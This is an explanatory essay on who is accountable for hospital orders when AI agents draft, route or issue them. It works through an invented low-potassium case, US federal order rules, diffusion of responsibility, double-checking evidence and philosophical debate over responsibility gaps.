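# Who is accountable for hospital orders when AI tools take over clinical tasks

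## How a hospital order is placed, carried out and answered for

A hospital order is an instruction, entered in a patient's record, for a treatment, test, referral or nursing task. Nearly all hospital care, from a brain scan to a sleeping pill, begins with an order. Physicians place most orders, but other practitioners also place them if their licence allows it. Pharmacists check drug orders. Nurses, technicians and laboratory staff then carry out the orders.

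The arrangement puts several trained people between a decision and the patient, but mistakes still get through. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public insurance for older and disabled people, writes guidance for hospital inspectors. One such document, *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), cites a 2007 Institute of Medicine estimate that medication errors harm at least 1.5 million people a year.

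Developers are now building AI tools that can take over some of the steps, such as reading a result, drafting an order, passing it on and checking whether anyone has acted. The person who did each step had a duty attached to it, and it is often unclear whether anyone still has that duty once software does the step. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies along with the federal rules, and listed unclear accountability among four gaps in how the United States governs AI in hospitals. To close that gap for orders, a hospital first has to know who had each duty before the software took over.

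### The potassium case

In an invented example, a patient on a general ward has weak kidneys. At 18:40 the laboratory reports a blood potassium of 2.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), below the normal range, which starts at about 3.5. Too little potassium can upset the rhythm of the heart, so someone should deal with this tonight. But weak kidneys clear potassium from the body slowly, so a dose that would be routine for other patients could push this patient's level too high, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Nurses and physicians both change shift at 19:00, twenty minutes after the laboratory reports the result.

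The day nurse sees the potassium result of 2.9 on his screen and pages the day physician. She has to decide whether to treat, how much to give, and whether to give it by mouth or into a vein. She also decides for herself what to check first. She compares the result with yesterday's, in case a drip running into the same arm diluted the sample. She looks up the latest kidney tests and whether the patient takes a water pill that would explain the potassium loss. She may also want a heart tracing and a magnesium level, since low magnesium makes low potassium hard to correct.

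At 18:50 she enters and signs two orders in the electronic record. The first is for a single dose of potassium by mouth, to be given now and smaller than usual because of the patient's kidneys. The second is for a repeat blood test at 23:00. The record system sends the drug order to the pharmacy's queue and the nurse's list of drugs due, and the blood test order to the laboratory's collection list.

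A pharmacist opens the drug order and checks the dose against the patient's kidney tests. He also checks whether the patient is already getting potassium, which drip fluid often contains, or taking blood-pressure drugs that make the body retain it. If the dose looks wrong, he phones the physician; otherwise, he releases the order.

At 18:56 the day nurse opens the order and marks it as seen. This mark is the acknowledgement, a record that the person due to carry out the order has received it. The drug has not yet come up from the pharmacy. At 19:00 he tells the night nurse that the potassium was 2.9, that the physician has signed for a dose, that the patient has not had it, and that a blood test is due at 23:00. The day physician tells the night physician the same and adds that she is worried about the patient's kidneys.

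The night nurse takes the dose to the bedside at 19:20 and checks the wristband against the record. Though no order told her to, she also checks whether the patient is awake enough to swallow and whether he has passed urine since the afternoon. She gives the dose and records the time. At 23:00 a technician draws the blood, and at 23:40 the laboratory reports 3.3. The night physician reads the result and decides whether to give more.

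Very little of this checking is recorded. The record includes two signed orders, the time of a dose and a laboratory value, but not the glance at yesterday's potassium or the pharmacist's look at the drip. A hospital that studies only its records when deciding which steps software could take over will miss much of the work its staff do.

### Whom the federal rules name

The main federal rules here are the Medicare Conditions of Participation, which a hospital must meet if it wants Medicare to pay for its patients. They bind the hospital. State licensing law binds the individual nurse or physician. Section 482.23 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) covers nursing and the giving of drugs, and section 482.24 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) covers the medical record. Set against the potassium case, they look like this:

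| Step | Who does it in the case | Whom sections 482.23 and 482.24 name |
|---|---|---|
| Enter and sign the drug order | Day physician | A practitioner who may write orders under state law and hospital policy, and who is responsible for the patient's care: 482.23(c)(3) |
| Date, time and authenticate any order | Day physician | The ordering practitioner, or another one responsible for the patient, "promptly": 482.24(c)(2) |
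| Check the drug order | Pharmacist | Nobody |
| Route the orders | Record system | Nobody |
| Acknowledge the order | Day nurse | Nobody |
| Give the dose | Night nurse | Nursing or other personnel with any licence the law requires, or someone under their supervision: 482.23(c)(2) |
| Record the dose | Night nurse | The person responsible for providing or evaluating the service: 482.24(c)(1) |
| Read the repeat result | Night physician | Nobody, though the record must contain the laboratory report: 482.24(c)(4)(vi) |

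The two sections name a person for each act, such as giving a drug or signing an order, but not for noticing that something has arrived. State law, accreditation standards and hospital policy fill much of this gap, in ways that vary from place to place. For the pharmacist's row, CMS has inspectors find out whether the pharmacy routinely reviews drug orders before the first dose, and whether staff settle their questions with the prescriber and write the discussion down. A general duty under 482.23(b) applies to every row, requiring a registered nurse to assign, supervise and evaluate each patient's nursing care. The patient therefore certainly has a nurse at 19:01, but whether a nurse is responsible for the potassium order depends on what the day nurse said at 19:00.

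Another gap is that a drug order does not have to state the patient's kidney function. CMS expects the order to give at least the patient's name, the date and time, the drug, dose, frequency and route, and the prescriber's name, with age and weight where the dose depends on them. The day physician could therefore write a complete and valid order for this patient without telling the night nurse about the patient's kidney function, the one fact that makes the order dangerous.

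For drugs on a regular schedule, CMS (2020) allows a dose to be given up to thirty minutes before or after the due time if a delay could do harm, and up to one or two hours before or after for most others. Immediate and one-time doses are among its examples of drugs that a hospital may exclude from scheduled dosing times. The guidance gives no limit in minutes for these, but the hospital must have a policy that ensures patients get them in time. That policy determines how soon a dose ordered "now" at 18:50 must be given.

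### Spoken orders and standing orders

If the day physician is helping at a cardiac arrest at 18:45 and cannot get to a computer, she can give the order by phone. Under 482.23, hospitals should use spoken orders infrequently, and only staff authorized by hospital policy may accept them. CMS guidance reprinted by ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, reserves spoken orders for when writing or typing the order would delay treatment. According to CMS (2013), inspectors check whether the hospital routinely has nurses read spoken orders back to the physician, and whether the nurse dated, timed and signed the order. The physician still has to authenticate the order afterwards. Physicians once had 48 hours to do this, but a rule in the Federal Register (2012) removed the federal limit and left the deadline to state law.

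Although spoken orders are riskier than typed ones, a named nurse acknowledges a spoken order by repeating it aloud and signing for it. An order typed into the record can sit on a list without any such acknowledgement, unless the hospital has built a way to record one.

A standing order turns the sequence round. The hospital approves a rule in advance for a defined situation, a nurse starts the treatment when a patient fits, and a physician signs for that patient later. Section 482.24(c)(3) sets four conditions:

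- The medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have reviewed and approved the rule.
- The hospital can show that it agrees with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups review it regularly. CMS accepts once a year.
- The ordering practitioner, or another one responsible for the patient, promptly dates, times and authenticates each use in the patient's record.

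CMS requires the written rule for a standing order to contain specific criteria for starting it. Staff must enter the order in the record when they start it or as soon as possible after. The responsible practitioner must be able to change it, cancel it or refuse to sign if the patient did not need it, and the record has to show that she did so. Flu and pneumococcal vaccines need no later signature. CMS does not allow standing orders for restraint or seclusion. For emergencies, an earlier CMS letter told inspectors that a standing order needs documenting and signing like any other, but that the timing of the paperwork should not hold up treatment.

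Hospitals use the phrase "order set" for two different things, which CMS distinguishes by who can start treatment. If the set is only a menu from which a physician builds an order for one patient, and treatment cannot begin until she has done so, it is not a standing order and the four conditions do not apply. If a nurse can begin treatment before a physician has ordered anything for that patient, the conditions apply whatever the hospital calls the set. Some order sets combine the two, and CMS gives the example of a physician's menu that includes a protocol for nurse-initiated potassium replacement. The hospital must put that protocol through the full review before adding it to the menu.

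We assume this hospital's protocol excludes patients with weak kidneys, as a cautious protocol would, so the day nurse has to page the physician instead of starting the potassium himself at 18:41. To start it anyway, he would have to decide for himself that the exclusion did not matter, and CMS forbids hospitals to use standing orders in a way that requires staff to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice.

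The guidance on standing orders dates from 2013 and the guidance on giving drugs from 2020, but both still seem to apply. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) revised dozens of sections of the inspectors' manual, and its list of changes includes neither piece of guidance.

The United Kingdom's closest equivalent to a standing order is the patient group direction, which a doctor and a pharmacist sign in advance. Only registered professionals whom the employer has authorized by name may use it. US rules, by contrast, let each hospital decide which categories of staff may start a standing order.

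### The nurse's duty to question an order

Even after a physician has signed an order, CMS expects staff to confirm what nurses call the "five rights" before every dose: patient, drug, dose, route and time. For the dose, the nurse is expected to confirm both that the amount in her hand matches the prescription and that the prescribed dose is not too high, too low or otherwise unsafe. If the day physician had entered the usual dose and forgotten to adjust it for the patient's kidneys, the night nurse would fail the check by giving that dose, even though it matched the order.

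State regulators put the duty on the nurse personally. In Washington State, the Nursing Care Quality Assurance Commission (2021) made nurses responsible for ensuring that an order is valid and complete before they act on it. The Washington State Board of Nursing's *Can the registered nurse call in medication ordered by an authorized provider* goes further and makes the nurse who carries out an order accountable for clarifying it if she has any reason to think it inaccurate, invalid, not properly authorized, harmful, or at odds with documented information. The kidney tests are documented in the same record as the order, so a nurse who said that nobody told her about the kidneys would have a weak defense.

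Hospitals turn this into procedure. The University of Toledo's *Clarifying medical care* (2021), a policy dating from 1978, has nearly the same list and directs the nurse to approach the prescriber first and staff to try to resolve the matter at the lowest level possible. Wording varies between states and between hospitals, and Washington and Toledo are only one example of each.

The duty works only if somebody exercises it. AAPC's *Don't Let Phone Orders Dial Up IJ Citations*, a trade newsletter article, describes a fatal potassium error in a nursing home. A physician phoned in an order with an abbreviation for a feeding tube, and the nurse neither read the order back nor asked about the abbreviation. She had to get the potassium from a supervisor, who did not question it either. The dose looked like an oral one, and the physician had given no instructions for diluting it for intravenous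 use, which should have been a clue that it was not meant for a vein. The case shows how two people who could each have questioned an order can both let it through, but it is a single adviser's account of one death outside a hospital, so it is not evidence of how often checks fail.

### Proposing, authorizing, doing and answering

Recommendation, authorization and execution are separate acts, though they are easy to confuse when one physician does her own thinking and typing. A recommendation is a proposal that nobody has to follow, as when the pharmacist phones to suggest half the dose. Authorization makes a proposed order valid, and in the potassium case it happens when the day physician signs. Execution is carrying out the order, which the night nurse does by handing over the dose and watching the patient swallow it. The signing rules in 482.23 and 482.24 all refer to a practitioner acting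 within state law, so a suggestion from anyone else, or from a program, remains a recommendation however complete it looks on the screen.

The owner of a step is the named person or role who must see that it happens and act if it does not. Ownership covers what still has to be done, and it can pass from one person to another. At 18:56 the day nurse owns the step of giving the potassium. After the shift change the night nurse owns it, and she must call the pharmacy if it has sent nothing by 19:30.

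Accountability means having to answer to the patient, the employer or a regulator for what someone did or failed to do. It stays with the same person after the shift ends. If the day nurse forgot to mention the dose at 19:00, he is still accountable for that the next morning, even though the task was no longer his. People who never handled the order can be accountable too. Under 482.23(a), the director of nursing is responsible for running the nursing service, including deciding how many nurses it needs, so she would have to explain why the night shift had so few nurses that nobody reached the patient until 21:00.

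Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. Malpractice and product liability law determine who pays. A court might order the hospital to pay the patient's family while the nurse who gave the dose keeps her licence and her job. A hospital can also have good liability insurance even if no one is responsible for the 23:00 blood test.

### Software that advises and software that acts

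Hospital software has given advice for decades, such as a warning that a dose is high for a patient's kidney function. The warning changes nothing until someone acts on it, and if it fails to appear, the physician still has to complete the order herself.

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes steps in other systems, such as the patient record, instead of only giving a person text or advice. Researchers often use the term more broadly. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of the following: worked in several steps where one result shaped the next, used outside tools or databases, kept a memory of the task from step to step, or coordinated several modules with separate jobs. It excluded programs that make one prediction or answer one question. By this test, a program that searches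 the record in six steps and then writes the physician a paragraph is an agent. The narrower meaning is more useful for assigning responsibility, because the physician still has to place the order after reading the paragraph.

If an agent in the narrower sense handled the 18:40 case, it would pick up the 2.9 result, retrieve the kidney tests, fill in the potassium order and the 23:00 blood test, and place both in the day physician's queue. After she signed, the agent would put the blood test on the laboratory's list and message the day nurse. Much of this is not yet ordinary practice. The 223 studies that Xu and colleagues examined come mostly from benchmarks and controlled tests, and products differ in how much they do. The sequence would still follow the signing rule, because a licensed physician signs, and a nurse would still give the dose. The agent would take over noticing what needs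 to be done and passing it on. Most of these tasks have "Nobody" in the last column of the table.

The rules on standing orders are less settled. In 2013, CMS wrote about nurses and "other authorized personnel" starting these orders, but it did not address a program that starts one automatically when a laboratory value crosses a set threshold.

If the agent's message fails at 18:52, the day physician, who has signed the order, will still believe that the dose is on its way. The day nurse used to watch for potassium results himself but now relies on the agent to do it, and he will have seen neither the result of 2.9 nor the order. At 19:00 he will tell the night nurse that the afternoon was quiet.

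## How a task loses its owner when software takes it over

Nobody broke a rule when the agent's message about the potassium order failed. Messages between people fail too, and the day nurse could have missed a page on any afternoon. But a person passing along the order would also have done other things on the way, and one of those would probably have caught the failure.

### The written job and the rest of it

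A job description might require the day nurse only to review laboratory results and inform the physician of abnormal ones, but he used to do much more. If a result expected at 18:30 had not come by 18:45, he noticed. If the physician did not answer a page, he paged again and then went to look for her. He phoned the pharmacy if it sent nothing, and he objected if the dose looked large for someone with weak kidneys. Nobody wrote these tasks down, because a competent nurse does them anyway and most come up only when something has already gone wrong.

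A hospital that sets up an agent has to write instructions for it, and will naturally base them on the written description of the job. The instructions might tell the agent to draft an order for the physician when a potassium result is below 3.5, and to message the nurse once the physician signs. These instructions are complete when everything works, but they don't cover a message that nobody opens unless someone thought to ask who used to deal with that.

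*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ordering a wheelchair for a patient, described by one interviewee, a PhD student in biomedical data science. Nurses, doctors and administrators pass forms to one another, and the order also depends on the insurer, on whether a chair is available and on the plan for sending the patient home. The paper points out that an agent which only fills in the forms misses the work that goes on between people. The person who used to fill them in probably also knew when the insurer had not replied, and would have phoned. Once software sends the forms, that person no longer has a reason to keep track.

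Then the people around the task adjust, as the day nurse did when he left the potassium results to the agent. From then on everyone near the order has a reason to believe that someone else is watching it:

| Who | What they see at 19:00 | Why they think someone has it in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Day physician | Her own signed order | The agent passes signed orders to the nurse |
| Pharmacist | An order he has checked and released | A nurse is waiting for the drug and will call if it does not come |
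| Day nurse | No new messages | The agent messages him when there is something to do |
| Night nurse | A handoff with no mention of potassium | The day nurse would have told her |
| Hospital IT staff | An agent that is running normally | Nurses and physicians would report a missing order |
| Developer | A product in daily use | The hospital's staff supervise it |

All six reasons are sensible, and the pharmacist's was even correct until recently. A nurse who had paged the physician about a patient's low potassium used to wait for the drug, and nobody told the pharmacist that this had changed.

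The failure is also hard to notice. A wrong dose leaves an entry that somebody may question the next day, but the intended recipient of a lost message cannot tell that it was ever sent. That is how the US Department of Veterans Affairs could lose thousands of orders in a queue that nobody was watching.

### Many hands and unseen bystanders

Thompson (1980) described part of this as the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual solutions, hierarchical and collective responsibility, both distort the idea of responsibility. For the missed potassium, the hierarchical solution would be to blame the chief executive, who has never heard of the patient. The collective solution would be to blame the hospital, which would let all six people in the table carry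 on as before.

Thompson preferred to consider people one at a time and ask whether each of them helped cause the result and whether they did so of their own will. Each question allows different excuses. The pharmacist can say that nothing he did caused the dose to go missing. The day nurse helped cause it by not looking, but he can say that he had no idea there was anything to look for. Such excuses can be sound, and an honest investigator might accept everyone's. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) later took up the problem in complex organizations, which include hospitals.

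The problem of many hands arises after something has gone wrong, when someone asks who was at fault. Darley and Latané (1968) had already studied people who still had time to act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, each subject overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that they alone could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people, whom they could not see, were also listening. Subjects who thought that others were listening felt less personally responsible and were slower to report the seizure. If the other listeners had made no difference, a gap that large would have occurred by chance less than one time in a hundred. Darley and Latané called the effect diffusion of responsibility.

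Oddly Psychology's *Bystander Effect*, an anonymous web summary, reports that 85% of subjects helped when they thought they were alone, 62% in the middle condition and 31% in the largest group. Its percentages deserve some caution because its numbers of bystanders differ from the paper's. The experiment has held up better than the news story that prompted it, in which dozens of neighbours did nothing as Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. Intropsych's *bystander apathy*, an online textbook page, reports that newspapers got much of the story wrong, but that the psychologists who publicized the errors still found the bystander research persuasive.

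The findings give little support to the idea that hospitals need staff who care more. In general, personality and background did not predict who would help. As van Rossum (2019) recounts, Darley and Latané thought those who did not report the seizure were, if anything, more upset than those who did. The subjects who did nothing seemed torn about what to do until the chance to act had passed.

The laboratory subjects were members of the public with no assigned duties, whereas nurses and physicians have duties that a licensing board can enforce, so responsibility may well diffuse less on a ward. But the subjects could not see one another, much like hospital staff. A pharmacist in the basement, for example, cannot see whether a nurse upstairs is waiting for a drug. An agent adds another supposed listener, one that nobody expects to get tired or take a break.

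### What a second checker is worth

The natural response to a missed error is to add another check. How much this helps depends on whether the people checking rely on each other to catch errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that physicians and software produce 400 orders on a ward and 8 are wrong.

| Who checks | Share of wrong orders missed | Wrong orders that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One attentive person, who catches 60% | 0.4 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 |
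| Two people who rely on each other and catch 30% each | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 8 × 0.49 = 3.9 |
| Two attentive people who work independently and catch 60% each | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 8 × 0.16 = 1.3 |

The hospital in the second row has doubled its checking staff but lets more errors through. Two equal checkers do better than one attentive person only if each catches at least 37% of errors alone. If each catches 30%, it takes three checkers to do better.

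Even the second row is optimistic, because multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 assumes that the two checkers' misses are independent. If both read the same AI-written summary and it leaves out the kidney tests, they will tend to miss the same orders. In the extreme case, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed, and 5.6 of the 8 get through. One of the two checkers can also be software, so the second row also describes a physician who checks less carefully because the agent has "already looked".

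Hospitals have long experience with sharing responsibility for a task, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, which required a double check for 3,563 of them. The second nurse checked independently for only 36 of those 3,563 doses. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by reading out the expected dose. When a double check was required, doses that got one had no clearly lower error rate than doses that did not, but errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check without having to.

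This was an observational study in one hospital, and its 36 independent checks were too few to test the third row of the table properly. It does suggest that the third row is rare in practice, even where everyone believes they are following it. A nurse who voluntarily asks for a second opinion because she is worried probably gets a better one than a nurse who needs a second signature, although nurses may also choose to double-check on calmer shifts. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double checking and found too little good evidence to say that it reduces errors.

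All of these checks require somebody to look at the order. The potassium order never reached the day nurse, so he could not have caught it, however attentive he was.

### Control, knowledge and the nearest human

The problem described so far does not depend on AI. A jammed pneumatic tube could also have lost the order. Philosophers who write about a "responsibility gap" mean a different problem that arises specifically from AI.

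Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, start from two conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. A person has to know enough about what she is doing, and she has to have enough control over it. Ignorance or lack of control excuses her only if it is not her own fault. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines undermine both conditions. In the version that Lang and colleagues give, his argument runs:

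1. When a system learns and adjusts its own performance while in use, people find it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to predict and control what it does.
2. A person can be morally responsible for what an AI system does only if people can sufficiently predict and control it.
3. So where they cannot, no human is an appropriate person to hold responsible, and there is a gap.

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, recounts one of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its makers have tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it raises more false alarms. A healthy patient may then go through the fear, cost and side effects of unnecessary treatment, and nobody seems to be responsible for any of it.

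Matthias was writing about machines that change their own rules as they run. His argument does not strictly apply to many hospital tools, whose models change only when the developer updates them. Lang and colleagues instead base their argument on opacity. Neither the clinician nor the programmer can explain why the tool gave its answer, even if the model has stopped learning.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, reach a similar view from hospital practice, using a tool for treating sepsis as their example. Clinicians, and the engineers whose job is to make such a system safe, have weaker control over its decisions and know less about how it reaches them. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues quote Habli and colleagues' conclusion that none of the people involved "robustly fulfill the traditional conditions of moral accountability". The word "robustly" allows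 for partial accountability. Habli and colleagues show that a physician who signs a dose proposed by software falls short of full accountability, but she may still have a good deal of it, because she knows something about potassium and can refuse to sign.

In practice, somebody usually gets the blame anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the failure. She compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. On the ward, the day nurse is the most likely to be blamed, because he was on duty, the result was in the record,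 and he told his colleague that the afternoon was quiet.

### What clinicians expect, and what developers say

For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Both professions expected to hand tasks over to AI but remain responsible for them. One physician said that "The AI did it, not me" would be no answer to a patient. A nurse expected patients to come to the nurses about a mistake by the AI, "even if it wasn't actually us who made the decision".

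They also expected to have to watch the system, check its entries and step in when it could not handle a case. Mache and colleagues call this new work second-order workload. "The work doesn't really go away," one nurse said. "It just shifts." Another thought it would be hard to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the system would still be running in the background. Several worried about having to monitor many automated processes at once. If they are right, the attentive checker who catches 60% will be hard to find, because monitoring the tools will use up staff's attention. One nurse predicted that people would stop questioning a system that usually works, as experiments on automation bias also suggest.

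Mache and colleagues conclude that staff cannot reasonably take full responsibility for actions they cannot observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. The interviews are good evidence of what staff fear but much weaker evidence of what will happen, because few hospitals run such systems and most answers were therefore guesses. The participants were volunteers, and the interviewers had just given them a standard description of AI that acts on its own, which may have shaped their answers.

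Clinicians in Jordan share the worry. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), nearly all participants thought the country had no clear law on AI liability and that this made them less willing to rely on AI. A consultant psychiatrist assumed the clinician of record would probably be liable for following a bad recommendation, but did not know whether the hospital or the software company would be too.

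Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States, including developers, researchers, physicians and a nurse practitioner, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop categories from the transcripts instead of testing an existing hypothesis. Participants disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers tended to use it for software that plans and uses tools, while people closer to clinical work used it for automating a fixed series of steps.

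According to the paper, this confusion lets each group place responsibility elsewhere. Developers can say they only made a tool. Hospitals can point to marketing that promised an autonomous system. Clinicians carry the liability whether they follow the advice or ignore it. The paper calls the result a "distributed lack of accountability", in which so many people share responsibility that it effectively belongs to nobody.

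This is a persuasive description of how the excuses fit together, and it closely resembles Thompson's problem of many hands, but the evidence for it is weaker. Interviews can show that people use a word differently, but the study did not follow an actual injury to see whether developers and hospitals passed the blame along. The sample leaned towards technical people, and the paper is a preprint that had not finished peer review. Nearly all participants also said that current systems work under human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". So at the end of 2025, the usual problem was that a person had to answer for software she only partly controlled.

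The wider literature gives few firm answers about accountability. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, 27 of which raised accountability. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible, and two noted that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly shape the decision as well. Studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Only six papers proposed governance rules specifying who does what and when to escalate. Strong and colleagues warn that making the clinician responsible by default does not by itself prevent the predictable errors people make when working with AI.

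### The case that there is no gap

Several philosophers deny that any responsibility is lost when software takes over a task. People in the hospital chose the agent, signed the contract, and decided that it would message the nurses. Daniel Tigard, whose argument Giubilini summarizes, holds that people who use an AI tool help cause the result and are therefore fit to answer for it. If the tool is opaque, they knew that when they decided to use it and should have taken it into account. Ezio Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for it. Lang and colleagues illustrate his view with clinicians who let software run a lottery for scarce hospital resources. The clinicians are just as responsible for who gets what as if they had thrown darts at a board.

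Opacity in medicine also predates AI. An experienced physician often cannot say exactly why a patient looks unwell, and her judgement may be biased in ways she does not know about. Doctors routinely prescribe drugs without a clear account of how the drugs work. Patients and courts still expect doctors to answer for these decisions, and the deniers see no reason to treat software differently.

Another argument is that no one is to blame for errors that fall within an accepted rate. Buyers of surgical gloves accept a small share of defective ones, because demanding perfection would leave hospitals short of gloves. By the same reasoning, if a diagnostic tool is right 97.5% of the time and the profession accepts that rate, nobody did wrong in the other 2.5% of cases.

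Giubilini argues that whether the gap exists depends on which kind of responsibility people mean. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener between being to blame for a harm and having to answer for it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because he had a duty not to hit anyone and he caused the death. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes neither, because he had no duty to guard against breaking vases. Clinicians have a duty to prevent harm to patients, so they have to answer for a wrong diagnosis by an AI tool they chose to use, even if they are blameless. It may be a perfectly good answer that the tool has a better record than they do.

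On this view, the case of the missed potassium looks almost ordinary. The hospital had a duty to get the drug to the patient and chose to send orders through an agent, so it has to explain itself to the family. The problem was that nobody had decided who must act when a message goes unopened. A hospital can fix that with a rule that names the person responsible, even while philosophical disagreements about machines remain unresolved.

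This argument is convincing for a lost message, since neither learning nor opacity played a part in the loss. It is less convincing when an agent proposes a strange dose for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. For such cases, Lang and colleagues reply that saying the tool met the accepted standard assumes the standard is good enough, which is the point in dispute. They also argue that causing harm is not sufficient for moral responsibility, especially when many people contributed to the harm.

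Lang and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI tool with a better diagnostic record classifies it as benign. He has disagreed with the tool before and been wrong, so he defers to it, and the patient dies of the cancer. He weighed his own judgement against a source he had good reason to think more accurate, rather than simply handing a chore to a machine. Lang and colleagues find it strange to blame him alone for a joint decision merely because software cannot be blamed.

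### Taking responsibility on purpose

Their way out is for people to take on the leftover responsibility willingly, although nobody could strictly blame them. They call this responsibilization, a term from the philosopher John Danaher, and they divide the work between two groups:

- **Developers** should take on foreseeing where and for whom the tool will go wrong, and preventing a repeat of an error that has already happened.
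- **Hospitals and their clinical staff** should take on explaining the tool's output to patients, and answering for harm afterwards, which can include compensation.

Lang and colleagues argue that the developer and the hospital should volunteer to take responsibility, even though neither is to blame, because the developer knowingly built an opaque tool and the hospital knowingly bought it. In their view, refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy, an odd category that they take from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. They concede that this asks people to be moral heroes, but they think that sharing the burden makes it bearable.

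Lang and colleagues also consider the worry that a clinician who says "it was my fault" invites a lawsuit. They reply that if the tool reduces errors overall, clinicians should come out ahead even on liability. That may be true on average, but it does little for a nurse who is facing a claim. The larger weakness is that the scheme is voluntary. They offer no detailed plan for writing it into law, and a developer can decline to take part. Lawyers have proposed ways to make the right party pay, but a court-ordered payment doesn't ensure that anyone will foresee the next error.

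In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) describe a related dispute over whether the people involved should have clearly divided responsibilities or share them. They favour joint accountability for decisions people make with AI assistance, partly to stop organizations from picking a scapegoat.

Several parties can be accountable at once, but an open task needs one owner. The next morning, it makes sense for the hospital, the developer and the staff to answer together, since each knows something the others do not. At 19:30, with the dose still not given, sharing is dangerous because each of the six people responsible can assume that another will deal with it. A hospital that adopts "shared responsibility" without saying whether it means accountability afterwards or ownership of the open task may well make the problem worse.

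### When nobody stands in between

Most of these arguments assume a clinician between the software and the patient. For Lang and colleagues, that clinician is a radiologist. Giubilini considers only cases in which a human makes the final decision, though he says that, with more analysis, his points plausibly extend to fully automated systems. Even an ordinary tool can act with nobody in between, as the agent did at 18:52, after the physician signed and before anything reached the nurse's screen.

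The day nurse did not choose the agent, which was already running when he came to work, so Tigard's argument from choice applies instead to the people who approved it and switched it on. Di Nucci's point about delegation clearly applies to them too. So does Kiener's test, because the hospital had a duty to prevent the harm and its decision helped cause it. The case against a responsibility gap therefore still holds when no clinician performs the task, but it now places responsibility on whoever in the hospital gave the agent its authority. The argument from accepted standards applies here only if someone has measured how often the agent loses or garbles an order and the profession has accepted that rate.

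The arguments on the other side mostly get stronger. If an agent placed orders without a signature, nobody would have the chance to refuse a strange dose, and the control that Habli and colleagues already found weak would weaken further. Developers could take on their part of Lang and colleagues' scheme unchanged, since foreseeing and correcting errors does not depend on a clinician at the bedside. Explaining the output to the patient would be harder, because no clinician would have weighed it. Blame could still fall on the nearest human, now the nurse who finds the patient. The problems of many hands and diffusion of responsibility would remain in full, because they do not depend on what the software can do.

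At best, the arguments that there is no accountability gap show who has to answer to the family. The executive who approved the agent is at home at 19:30 and cannot notice that the drug has not arrived, so the order still needs an owner who is on shift.

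## Deciding how much authority an AI tool gets over orders

In the potassium case, the hospital let its agent draft orders and pass them on, but kept the physician's signature. It could have given the agent less to do, or a good deal more. What a hospital mainly has to decide is who authorizes an order once software is involved, and there are roughly four arrangements:

| Level | Who authorizes the order | What speaks for it | Duty that can lose its owner |
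|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool suggests an order | The clinician, who writes it herself | A wrong suggestion does nothing until somebody acts on it | Noticing a problem that the tool did not mention |
| 2. The tool prepares an order for signature | The clinician who signs | It saves typing, and the draft may include something she would have forgotten | The checking she used to do while writing the order |
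| 3. The tool acts under a standing order | The committee that approved the rule, and a clinician who signs afterwards | Treatment starts without waiting for anyone to answer a page | Seeing that this patient is an exception the rule did not foresee |
| 4. The tool issues orders alone and calls a person for exceptions | Nobody for the individual order, only whoever approved the tool | It works at any hour and leaves clinicians free for hard cases | Recognizing that a case the tool treats as routine is not routine |

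One product can have different levels of authority for different kinds of orders, so a hospital has to choose a level for each kind.

### The potassium order on each level

A tool on the first level would show the day physician a note at 18:40 that the patient's potassium is 2.9, the kidneys are weak and a small oral dose of potassium may be suitable. She still has to open an order and choose the dose, but after a year of reliable notes she may no longer check the results herself.

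The agent in the earlier example works on the second level. The clinician's signature satisfies the federal signing rule, which is a large part of this level's appeal. But she used to look up the kidney tests because she had to work out the dose herself, and now the dose is already filled in. She is still formally responsible for checking it, though experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that she will always catch a wrong one.

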